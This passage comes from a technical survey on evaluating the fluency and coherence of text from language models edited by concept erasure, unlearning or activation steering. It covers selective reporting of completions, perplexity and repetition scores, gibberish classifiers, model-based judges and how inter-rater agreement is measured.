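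Selection can also make an edit that removed factual gender entirely seem to have preserved it. Suppose that after the edit, a model writes "she" in half of its completions and "he" in the other half, whoever the sentence is about. Among three completions about a grandmother, at least one has "she" with probability 0.88, and the same goes for "he" and a grandfather. A researcher who picks the most natural completion for each prompt can print the correct pronoun for both 77% of the time.

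Steering experiments also suggest that a completion can be coherent and still use the wrong pronouns, so choosing completions for coherence may not exclude these errors. As a control, Turner and his colleagues added a random vector ten times as large as their "anger" vector. The text stayed about as coherent as the unedited model's, but the model began to use female pronouns for Shrek, the male ogre of the animated films.

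Steered models can also keep returning to one subject. A commenter on *experiments in evaluating steering vectors* objected that some completions were "monomaniacal" because they turned to weddings whatever the prompt was about. After a prompt about science as an antidote to superstition, the model wrote that it was not a wedding expert. The problem is easy to see when the prompt is about science, but a reader who saw only a completion about a party might think the steering had worked perfectly.

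### How to report completions

The following procedure keeps the three completions that readers find useful, and adds enough evidence to show how typical they are.

1. Before looking at any output, fix the prompts, the seeds, the decoding settings and the length of the completions. Include prompts with factual gender, and decide how many times to train the eraser.
2. Generate at least 100 completions per prompt from the edited and unedited models, with seeds matched between the models. Save all of them.
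3. Count the pronouns in the full set, and estimate how often the text is sound from a random part of it.
4. Print the completions from the first three seeds for each prompt, side by side for the two models. If space allows only one, use the first.
5. If the printed completions are selected in any other way, state how many there were to choose from, what "best" meant and who chose. Select from the unedited model by the same rule.
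6. Publish every completion, including the ones from prompts that didn't work.

A researcher has to choose the seeds before seeing any output, because afterwards they could justify almost any choice of three. Random selection from a saved set works equally well. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) draws each printed sample at random from a fixed set of 1,024, with no inspection or filtering. It also leaves in special markers and unreadable characters. Keeping them matters for edited models, because a marker in the middle of a sentence may be the clearest sign that the edit has damaged something.

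Stating the number of completions doesn't disclose every kind of selection. Turner and his colleagues chose the "Love" vector for their opening example because it gave especially good results, and mentioned that slight variations on the Eiffel Tower prompt worked much worse. In erasure, a researcher can try several layers, directions, reference points or training runs and report the one with the best text. The formula for best of n can't correct for this unless the report states how many combinations the researcher tried, and even then the correction would be approximate, because completions from the same edited model tend to succeed or fail together. The safest approach is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and generate the printed completions from another.

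Whoever judges the completions shouldn't know which model wrote them. A reader who expects the edited model to be worse may blame the edit for an odd sentence that they would dismiss as ordinary GPT-2 clumsiness if the original model had written it. Shuffling the completions and removing the labels prevents this. The shuffle should also separate matched pairs, because the two completions often begin with the same words and the reader could work out which one departs from the original.

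Someone reading single completions blind will still miss that every completion uses the same pronoun, so the evaluator also needs to check the pronouns across the whole set. Counting can miss problems too. Turner and his colleagues added the wedding vector at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, and the completions averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words, respectively. Adding it at the end gave the highest count, but those completions were incoherent.

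## Scoring soundness with perplexity and repetition counts

Nobody can carefully read every completion in a set of several hundred, so evaluators also use scores that a program can compute. The most common is perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text with the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎))

Here p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

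An evaluator can compute perplexity with any model on any text. The edited model can score text that people wrote, to test whether it still predicts ordinary language. Or a second, unedited model can score the edited model's text, to test whether that text resembles ordinary language. These tests are easy to confuse. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on unlearning, uses perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles to assess the fluency and diversity of text. That score measures how well a model predicts the articles, but not whether the model's own text is diverse.

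### Human text scored by the edited model

An edited model's perplexity on human-written text clearly reveals severe damage. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2024) removes large sets of facts from models and measures log perplexity on 1,000 samples of web text. GPT-2 XL scored 2.66 before any edit, which is a perplexity of about 14. After the paper's own method removed the largest set of facts, the score was 2.75. An earlier unlearning method, SeUL, raised the score to 96.95.

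On a smaller set of facts, SeUL's score was 10.82. This is the natural logarithm of 50,257, the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the edited model predicted the text no better than if it had given every token the same probability. A score of 96.95 is far worse, so the model must have been giving high probability to the wrong tokens.

Belrose and colleagues used the same kind of test when they erased part of speech at every layer with LEACE and with SAL. The comparison on LLaMA 7B described earlier was one of seven. These are the results for the other six models, in bits per byte:

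| Model | No edit | Random subspace removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

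LEACE did less damage than SAL on every model, but on three of the four Pythia models, the LEACE version still predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect, so Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech. But removing a few random directions is a weak control, as in the GPT-2 case.

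They also edited BERT one layer at a time. LEACE affected BERT's word predictions only mildly up to layer 8, and most strongly at layer 11. Twenty rounds of INLP affected them most at layer 6. INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so its effect may have little to do with part of speech.

If a token averages four bytes, LLaMA 7B's rise from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 120. The edited model's text could be ungrammatical, repetitive or only vague. Belrose and colleagues generated no text from the edited models, so their results don't show which.

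The choice of human text also affects what the score means. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) divides the edited model's perplexity by the original model's for each collection of texts. The ratio should be near 1 on text the model should still handle well, but a higher ratio on text about the erased subject is compatible with success. An edit can also lower perplexity by making the model favor a topic. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used the steering method described earlier to add a wedding vector to GPT-2 XL, then scored sentences from 300,000 web documents. Perplexity fell on sentences about weddings and stayed about the same on the rest. Someone who measured it only on wedding text might conclude that steering had improved the model.

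A model's score on human text may not show a tendency to fall into loops, because the model always continues from words that a person wrote and never from its own text.

Perplexity can also hide damage to a few important tokens, because they hardly affect an average over thousands. Suppose one token in 50 is "she" or "he", with equally many of each, and the unedited model gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.88. After an edit, the model favors "he" everywhere. The probability of "he" where it is correct stays at 0.88, but the probability of "she" where it is correct drops to 0.02. The average log probability falls by 0.01 × ln(0.88/0.02), or about 0.038. This raises a perplexity of 20 to 20.8, which most papers would report as almost no damage. Averaging only over the places where the human text has "she" would reveal the problem, since perplexity there rises from 1.1 to 50.

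### The edited model's text scored by another model

Turner and colleagues also scored the text their steered models wrote. They used davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to compute each continuation's perplexity given its prompt, which they called disfluency. In one test, steering was supposed to make continuations less toxic. In two others, the task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment.

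| Model | Disfluency, toxicity test | Disfluency, positive to negative | Disfluency, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 8.9 | 8.95 | 9.38 |
| OPT, steered | 13.8 | 24.2 | 20.95 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3, steered | 6.7 | 8.6 | 15.2 |

On Llama 3, reducing toxicity barely lowered fluency by this measure, but toxicity also fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108. Reversing the sentiment of a review raised perplexity more on both models. Part of that increase may not reflect a loss of fluency, because perplexity also rises when well-written text has surprising content, such as a sudden complaint in an enthusiastic review.

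The comparison of each model with and without steering is more reliable than the comparison between methods, because the methods were not all tested the same way. Competing methods seem to do much worse, and the highest disfluency in the toxicity test was 56.6, for a method called PREADD-D. But Turner and colleagues took many of the competitors' scores from earlier papers, which sampled from the full distribution. In their own runs, they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 30% of the probability, which usually makes text more predictable. They also penalized tokens that had already appeared. PREADD's scores also came from an older scoring model, davinci-001.

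Perplexity was much less sensitive in a 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers looked for a direction that represents utility (how pleasant a situation is). They used pairs of situation descriptions, one more pleasant than the other, and found directions in several ways, including logistic regression (a linear classifier), the difference between class averages, and the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate".

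The researchers tested each direction on classification, steering and erasure, and the rankings differed. Logistic regression classified best, with an accuracy of about 83%, but steered significantly worse than the other methods in later layers. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction reached about 78% accuracy without any training data. Removing either of these directions had no visible effect on a newly trained classifier. Removing the difference between class averages worked about as well as LEACE. After either of these two edits, the new classifier still scored slightly above 50%, because the researchers trained it on different examples from the ones they had used to fit the edit.

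The researchers checked the steered text by having the model continue each of 500 openings for 40 tokens and computing the perplexity. When they steered at layer zero, the text was nonsense and perplexity rose. At every other layer, perplexity barely changed. The text at those layers may have been fine, or perplexity may have missed subtler problems. They evaluated removal only with classifiers and reported no text written after it, so the experiment can't show whether the model could still write without the directions that were best to remove.

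### Why a loop scores better than prose

Low perplexity doesn't mean that text is sound, because repetitive text is easy to predict. If a model keeps repeating a phrase and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ordinary prose might score 20. Even if the repetition starts after ten tokens of ordinary prose, the perplexity of a 100-token completion is only about 1.5.

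A probability of 0.9 is realistic for a loop. *DharmaOCR* (2026), citing Holtzman and colleagues, attributes loops to feedback in which each repetition of a phrase leads the model to give the next one a higher probability. A model that has learned this pattern will give repetitions high probabilities both when writing a loop and when scoring one.

The feedback is an even bigger problem if the edited model scores its own completions, as in *Decouple to Forget* (2026). A lower perplexity then mostly means that the model was confident in what it wrote. A broken model that repeats one word with complete certainty gets a perplexity of 1, the best possible score.

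Averages can hide both kinds of failure. Suppose one completion is a loop with a perplexity of 1.1 and another, equally long, is a string of random words with a perplexity of 400. Averaging the log probabilities over both texts and then exponentiating gives √(1.1 × 400), or about 21, which would look like ordinary prose. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities of the individual texts, which would give about 201. That is high enough to reveal the random words, but not the loop. It is better to plot the scores of all completions next to those of the unedited model, and to treat unusually low scores as a warning too.

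### Fluency on prompts about the erased subject

A model that has lost a body of knowledge may write normally until a prompt comes near the subject, so testing fluency only on ordinary prompts can miss the damage. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called RMU what pigment makes plants green. It correctly answered chlorophyll, but when they put a passage about biosecurity review before the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa". Its accuracy on general multiple-choice questions fell from 56.4% to 29.4% when each question followed an example from the hazardous subject.

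Gandikota and colleagues therefore measure fluency on prompts about the erased subject. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), has the four aims described earlier, which they call innocence, specificity, robustness and seamlessness (fluency).

ELM starts from the original model's own sense of what an expert would write. It compares the model's next-token probabilities after a prefix introducing a novice with those after a prefix introducing an expert, and trains the edited model toward

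P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where x is the next token and η controls the strength of the edit. With the setting that Gandikota and colleagues chose, η = 500, even a token that is only 1% more probable for the expert loses a factor of about 145 relative to a token that is equally probable for both. Such large changes could easily make text incoherent, and in small models this training alone did.

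They added a fluency loss to fix this. For each prompt about the erased subject, they add a standard sentence proposing a change of topic, generate a continuation from the modified probabilities, and train the edited model to predict that continuation. To measure fluency, they prompt the model with questions about hazardous subjects, let it write up to 500 tokens, and compute the perplexity of the text with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, because they think a model's scores for its own text may be biased.

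| Model | Original | RMU | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 26.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.4 |

RMU trains the model's activations on the erased subject toward a random vector, and RepNoise trains them to resemble noise. On the first two models, ELM's text clearly had the lowest perplexity of the three. Leaving out the fluency loss raised ELM's perplexity on Zephyr from 11.0 to 29.8, but larger models didn't need this loss. Perplexity on Qwen2.5 32B was 4.8 with the loss and 5.1 without it, and on Llama 3 70B it was slightly better without the loss, at 4.3 compared with 4.8.

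The results for the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models are harder to explain if lower perplexity means better text. All three edited versions of Llama 3 8B had lower perplexity than the original. The version edited with RMU had the lowest, although RMU had reduced its accuracy on general knowledge from 62.1% to 40.1%. Repetition would produce this pattern, but the perplexity scores alone aren't enough to confirm that it did.

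On the Instruct version, ELM had the highest perplexity, but only it came close to erasing the hazardous knowledge. It lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU left it at 46.2% and RepNoise at 59.9%. A model that retains the information can still write predictable text about the subject, so its text can look more fluent after a failed erasure than after a successful one. The same happened with Zephyr when Gandikota and colleagues left out the erasing part of the training. The model retained its knowledge of hazardous biology, and its perplexity was 2.7, less than half the original's.

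The score fails most clearly on a variant trained with random targets for both erasure and fluency. Its perplexity was 9.54, better than the full method's 11.0, yet its printed sample begins "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and continues in the same way up to 9.

The full method doesn't always produce sound text either. When asked about two families of viruses, the edited model wrote "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then suggested that the topic was too dangerous. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks semantic coherence, even when it is fluent.

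### Counting repeated words

A program can detect many loops by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. The distinct-n ratio is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. N-gram entropy also takes into account how evenly the text uses them:

H = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the share of all n-grams that are n-gram k. For example, the text "she said she said she said" has five word pairs. Three are "she said" and two are "said she", so the distinct-2 ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. The entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits. If all five pairs had been different, the ratio would be 1 and the entropy 2.32 bits.

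The work that introduced ROME, a method for editing single facts in a model, used n-gram entropy to detect repetitive text. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) applies it to unlearning and calls a weighted average of the entropies for word pairs and triples "fluency". The name is misleading because a string of random words hardly ever repeats a pair, so its entropy is close to the maximum for its length. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it describes text with high single-token entropy as more readable. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* is more careful and notes that neither a higher nor a lower value establishes better quality.

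Perplexity under a second model helps detect random words, which entropy alone misses because they score high on both measures. Entropy is still needed to detect simple loops, because their perplexity is low and so is their entropy.

Counting word pairs misses some loops, however. The "crefactor" sample has 18 words if we ignore the commas, and ten of them are "crefactor". But the number next to it keeps changing, so all 17 word pairs are different. The distinct-2 ratio is therefore 1, the maximum, and the pair entropy is as high as it can be for a text of that length. Counting single words shows the repetition, since only nine of the 18 are different. An evaluator should therefore compute the ratio for single words as well as for longer sequences.

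The scores also depend on the text's length. If "she said" repeats 50 times, the distinct-2 ratio falls to 2/99, or about 0.02, while the entropy stays close to 1 bit. Ordinary text also repeats more word pairs as it gets longer, which lowers its ratio, although its entropy usually rises. Scores are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length. Counting n-grams in windows of 128 tokens, as *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* does, is one solution.

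Another way to detect loops is to measure how much of a text a single repeated sequence takes up. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper about models with some of their weights removed, calls this coverage. Even the intact model had a dominant loop in 26.6% of its outputs under greedy decoding and 5.9% when sampling. When the researchers changed only the two tokens where a loop began, the rates fell to 10.8% and 0.7%. Small changes in probability, like the many an eraser makes, can therefore decide whether a loop starts.

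The edited model needs to be compared with the unedited one, using the same prompts and decoder, because ordinary models differ widely in how often they repeat themselves. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of all outputs from several model families, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. If an edited Qwen model loops in 10% of completions, the eraser may not be the cause.

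Repetition scores can detect damage that a knowledge test misses, provided there is a baseline to compare them with. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports a repetition score for each method it compares, and most edited models stay close to the original's 559. The model edited with JensUn, an unlearning method, got a perfect score for forgetting and 45.4% on general knowledge, slightly above the original's 45.1%. But its repetition score was 369, far from every other model's. Other tests in the paper showed that it had also lost much of what it was supposed to remember.

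### Gibberish classifiers

Several recent benchmarks use a classifier trained to recognize nonsense. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) included one in *OpenUnlearning*, a framework that combines three unlearning benchmarks. They apply it to the edited model's answers about the forgotten material, where they expect the worst damage. They then take the harmonic mean of this fluency score and a measure of how well the model answers other questions. This mean is low if either score is low, so a model can't make up for gibberish by answering other questions well.

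The combined score still doesn't show which part failed. A method called GradDiff had a utility score of 0.79, which could mean 0.79 on both parts or a perfect score on one and 0.65 on the other. A larger average can also obscure the utility score. GradDiff came last of eight methods when Dorna and colleagues combined utility with forgetting and privacy, but first when they left out privacy.

The classifier also seems to disagree with people who have read the text. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on closer inspection, models trained with NPO and IdkDPO often gave nonsensical and inconsistent answers. In OpenUnlearning, the two methods scored 0.99 and 0.95 on utility, which includes the classifier's fluency score. Dorna and colleagues tuned each method over 27 trials, partly for utility, so they may have found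 settings that avoid the nonsense. The classifier may also fail to recognize it.

The classifier's intended use gives some reason to suspect the latter. According to its page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *autonlp Gibberish Detector 492513457*, people can use it to moderate content and to check what users type into chatbots. It sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text. The page gives "Madhur study in a teacher" as an example of mild gibberish. Clean text forms a complete and meaningful sentence on its own, such as "I love this website". That sentence would therefore count as clean even as an answer to a question about viruses.

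The page reports an accuracy of 97.36% on validation data, but completions from an edited model may be very different from that data. Even at the same accuracy, the classifier could be unreliable when gibberish is rare. Suppose 2% of completions are gibberish and the classifier misjudges 2.6% of both good and bad ones. It would then flag about 4.5% of completions, and more than half of those would be fine. Anyone who uses it should read samples of both the completions it flags and the ones it passes.

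Later papers have adopted this approach. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) takes its fluency measure from OpenUnlearning. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies a classifier with the same four classes to models that answer questions about images. It does so because a model can reach zero accuracy on the forgotten material by writing irrelevant characters, which is not the goal of unlearning.

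In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) count a prompt as a success only if the response has the intended behavior and isn't degenerate, so gibberish doesn't count as a change in behavior. They also report how many prompts produce a degenerate response at one or more steering strengths. But a prompt counts as a success if any of the strengths they try works, which favors the method much as showing the best of three completions would.

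Other researchers have a language model judge the text. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a model to check whether a response contains any gibberish, including loops, word salad and answers that trail off into nonsense. The prompt excludes wrong answers and refusals, which keeps coherence separate from correctness. *CRISP* (2025) instead has a model grade fluency from 0 to 2.

### One pronoun in varied sentences

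None of these scores is designed to detect a model that writes "he" for everyone in otherwise good sentences. A gibberish classifier would classify each sentence as clean. N-gram scores depend on how often each sequence occurs, not on which words it contains, so changing every "she" to "he" in a completion that doesn't already contain "he" leaves its distinct-n ratio and entropy the same.

Pooling the completions before measuring entropy hardly helps. If 100 completions of 20 words each contain one pronoun, "she" in half of them and "he" in the other half, pronouns are 5% of the words. Changing every "she" to "he" then lowers the entropy of single words by 0.05 × 1 bit, or 0.05 bits. Varied text of that length has an entropy of several bits per word, and a different choice of topics could easily change it by more than 0.05 bits.

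A wrong pronoun raises perplexity under a second model only slightly. Suppose that, after a prompt about a grandmother, the scoring model gives "she" a probability of 0.88 and "he" a probability of 0.02. Writing "he" instead of "she" then raises the perplexity of a 20-token completion from 20 to about 24. Sound completions often differ from one another by more than that.

The scoring model also has stereotypes. If, after "The nurse said that", it gives "she" a probability of 0.70 and "he" a probability of 0.20, a completion with "he" has a perplexity of about 21.3 when the same completion with "she" has a perplexity of 20. An edit that removes the stereotype will therefore make the text look slightly less fluent.

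The pronoun entropy described earlier does better. In the invented counts for the nurse prompt, it is 1.00 bits for the sound model and 0.09 bits for the collapsed one. But for the grandmother prompt it is 0.09 bits for both models, because each almost always uses one pronoun, so you have to look at the counts to see which model is right.

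## Asking people or models whether the text makes sense

A completion can have ordinary perplexity, repeat nothing and still be absurd, so a person or a model has to read it. People can read a few hundred completions. For larger sets, researchers usually rely on a model judge, a language model that grades another model's text. The evaluator must define "makes sense" before grading starts, whether people or a model do the grading.

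### Four meanings of "makes sense"

| Standard | Prompt | Completion that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | My grandmother said that | she were tired and want to go home. |
| Consistency within the passage | My grandmother said that | she had never owned a dog and that her dog was asleep. |
| Fit to the prompt | Describe the scent of a rose. | A bicycle has two wheels. |
| Truth | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | It is in the center of Rome. |

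Each completion fails one of the standards that matter for its prompt and meets the rest. If a judge gives each completion a single grade and the average falls from 9 to 7 after an edit, we can't tell whether the model's grammar got worse or it lost knowledge.

An edit may be meant to remove knowledge from the model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, print an answer from a model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Asked "Who is Lupin?", it replied that "Lupin" is a French word for a thief or burglar. The answer is grammatical but wrong about the character, so a judge that marks down every falsehood would count this successful erasure as damage.

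### What "Mary lost his keys" could mean

"Mary lost his keys" could be a pronoun error, but it could also be correct if the sentence before it was "John lent Mary his car". If the evaluator wants the model to ignore gender, the erasure is meant to produce sentences like this.

A judge needs the preceding text and the aim of the erasure, as well as the sentence itself, to choose between these readings. Without the aim, it will probably judge the sentence by ordinary usage and penalize an eraser for doing what its designer wanted.

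Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) fixed a similar mismatch in *Steer Like the LLM*. They steered models to answer in other languages, but the coherence judge they had adopted from earlier work required proper English. They changed its instructions so that it wouldn't mark down a successful answer in another language.

### How a model judge grades a text

The judge receives instructions, a description of each grade, the original prompt and the completion. Some judges also get a reference answer. The judge writes a grade, often with a short justification, and a program combines the grades.

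A widely copied scheme comes from *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods that control what a model writes. The judge gives three separate grades of 0, 1 or 2. They measure whether the text contains the intended concept (c), whether it responds to the instruction (r) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and grades of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The ordinary averages would be 1.67 and 1.33, so a complete failure on one standard would lower the score only moderately.

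This matters because a model can easily do well on two of the three by giving up the third. An unsteered model, for example, writes fluent, relevant text without the concept. The same problem affects erasure, since an unedited model keeps all its abilities but erases nothing, and a model that writes only gibberish no longer discusses the subject but can't write usable text either.

The overall score also depends on whether we average the grades before or after taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one completion gets 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance, and another gets 0 and 2. The harmonic mean is 0 for each completion, but if we average the grades first, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean. Suslik and colleagues average first, so we can't tell from their overall score whether the same completions failed on both standards.

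Even a harmonic mean can rise while one of the grades falls, because it rises most when the lowest grade improves. For example, if the average concept grade rises from 0.5 to 0.8, relevance drops from 1.8 to 1.4, and the third grade stays at 1.8, the harmonic mean rises from 0.96 to 1.19. Something like this happened when Heyman and Vandeputte tested their steering method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The method scored 0.871 overall, compared with 0.731 for prompting the model, but when they looked at the three grades separately, they found that its answers were noticeably less relevant.

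### Grades for erased models

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* introduces PISCES, a method that finds features of a subject in a model's weights and suppresses them. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* scores erasure, specificity (whether other knowledge survives) and coherence separately. To measure coherence, the researchers gave each edited model 50 everyday tasks, such as listing three steps for staying healthy. A judge then graded how well each response followed the instruction and how coherent it was. These are the averages over eleven erased subjects in Gemma 2 2B, as percentages of the unedited model's scores:

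| Method | Erased subject (lower is better) | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |

MEMIT, which was designed for editing individual facts, erased the subjects about as well as ELM but halved the coherence of the model's text. With ELM, the text stayed coherent, but the model's accuracy on similar subjects fell by almost half. The erasure score alone would not show either problem.

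The coherence scores near 100 come from tasks unrelated to the erased subjects, so they are weak evidence that the models write coherently about those subjects. RMU has the highest score in the table, yet a different model treated with RMU gave Ling and colleagues "This is a saaaa" near its erased subject.

The researchers checked their judge against people for correctness, not coherence. Three graduate students marked 120 answers as right or wrong, and a statistical test compared the judge with each student in turn. The judge did well enough to replace two of the three. This result supports the erasure and similar-subject scores but provides little evidence about coherence.

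Suslik and colleagues looked for damage closer to the subject. Their method, EMBER, edits token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. It splits them into features that small groups of tokens share, then subtracts the features that belong to the subject. Combined with an edit to later parts of the network, EMBER lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased subjects from 84.4% to 29.1%, where guessing gives 25%. The judge's average grade on everyday tasks fell only from 1.96 to 1.92 out of 2.

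They then wrote a prompt for each edited token that was supposed to use it in an unrelated sense, such as "Tell me about Prince Harry" for the token "Harry". A judge compared the edited model's answer with the unedited model's and chose one of three labels:

- Consistent: the answer conveys essentially the same information.
- Semantic shift: the answer is readable, but the information has changed or disappeared, or the model asks for clarification.
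- Incoherent: the answer is broken, empty or too repetitive to mean anything.

After Valentine's Day was erased from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose correctly, but it now defined romance as a genre instead of an emotion. When asked for a romantic movie, it got stuck repeating itself. An average of 1.92 on everyday tasks would not show this serious damage.

Incoherent answers were concentrated among the tokens most specific to the erased subject, even for methods that don't edit embeddings. This may be partly because some of the prompts were about the erased subject. Some tokens have no meaning unrelated to it, and the printed examples include "Who is Voldemort?"

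The comparison with the unedited model's answer is useful, but this judge has some weaknesses as a test of whether text makes sense:

- It ignores a word repeated once or twice, so an answer about "the first Harry Harry Potter book" counts as consistent. That is sensible for testing knowledge and too lenient for testing grammar.
- Its instructions identify which answer came from the erased model, so it isn't blind. Elsewhere in the study, Suslik and colleagues hid the subject's name from a model that described features, because they worried that the name would bias it. The same worry applies here.
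- They report no comparison between its labels and human ones.

They also retested PISCES on eight subjects. On Llama, its average grade was 1.66 out of 2, or about 85% of the unedited model's, whereas the original paper had reported 99.3% on eleven subjects. The gap seems to be mainly due to tuning, because the retest used the settings that did best on multiple-choice questions, which PISCES wasn't designed for. When Suslik and colleagues chose settings using open questions instead, the grade was about 1.9. A coherence score therefore applies only to the settings used, and other settings of the same method can reduce coherence much more.

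### Measuring lost coherence in steering studies

Steering studies face the same trade-off, because stronger steering changes behavior more but also damages the text more. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use one judge to grade the behavior they want, honesty or compassion, and another to grade only the language, both from 0 to 100. They accept a steering setting only if its coherence score is at least 90% of the model's score when it behaves well without steering.

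For honesty, that unsteered score was 95, so the minimum was 85.5. Their three steering methods scored between 87 and 89. An average of 87 could mean that every completion got slightly worse, or that nine in ten still score 95 and the tenth is nonsense that scores 15. Reporting the share of completions below some threshold would distinguish these cases.

Heyman and Vandeputte instead adjust each method's strength until all the methods produce equally coherent text, then compare how well they steer. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their best method that edits a single layer scored 91.1 for the intended personality traits when coherence was 80 out of 100, and the best method that edits all layers scored 98.9. When they required as much coherence as prompting achieves, the scores fell to 66.8 and 95.8. Methods that perform similarly at one level of coherence can differ widely at another,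 and the same is probably true of erasers whose strength can be adjusted.

Herbster and colleagues also had their judge compare pairs of responses, and they present the resulting ranking as independent support for the grades. The ranking is weaker evidence than an independent check would be, because the same model made both kinds of judgment and could make the same mistakes in each. They also measured the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text, which is a better cross-check.

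### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose people read 100 completions and call 90 of them sound. A judge that answers "sound" every time agrees with them 90% of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance given how often each rater uses each label. People say "sound" 90% of the time and this judge says it 100% of the time, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals pₒ, so κ is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

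A judge that does read the text can have lower raw agreement:

| | Always "sound" | Reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sound texts passed, out of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Broken texts caught, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| κ | 0 | 0.53 |

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the difference between raw agreement and κ "kappa deflation". The difference can be large, as in a study with 80% agreement and a κ of 0.59 cited by the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

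Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every text gets the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people marked whether each step of a legal argument was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but their κ was 0.14, because nearly every step was present and chance agreement was about 96.5%. Kappa also changes with the mix of broken and sound texts. The judge in the right-hand column would have a κ of 0.70 if half the texts were broken, although it would be no better at judging them. So a report should also give the share of broken texts the judge catches and the share of sound texts it wrongly flags.

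### How well judges agree with people

Recent measurements of language-model judges cover a wide range of tasks. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had judges decide whether two entries described the same thing, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had one decide whether a response broke a given rule. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge to mark answers about law, and *NormasTCU* (2026) compared judges with people at grading how relevant documents were to a search.

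| Study | κ, judge and people | κ, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.90 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 0.74 (from its published percentages) | 0.88 |
| *NormasTCU* (weighted κ) | mostly 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.73 |

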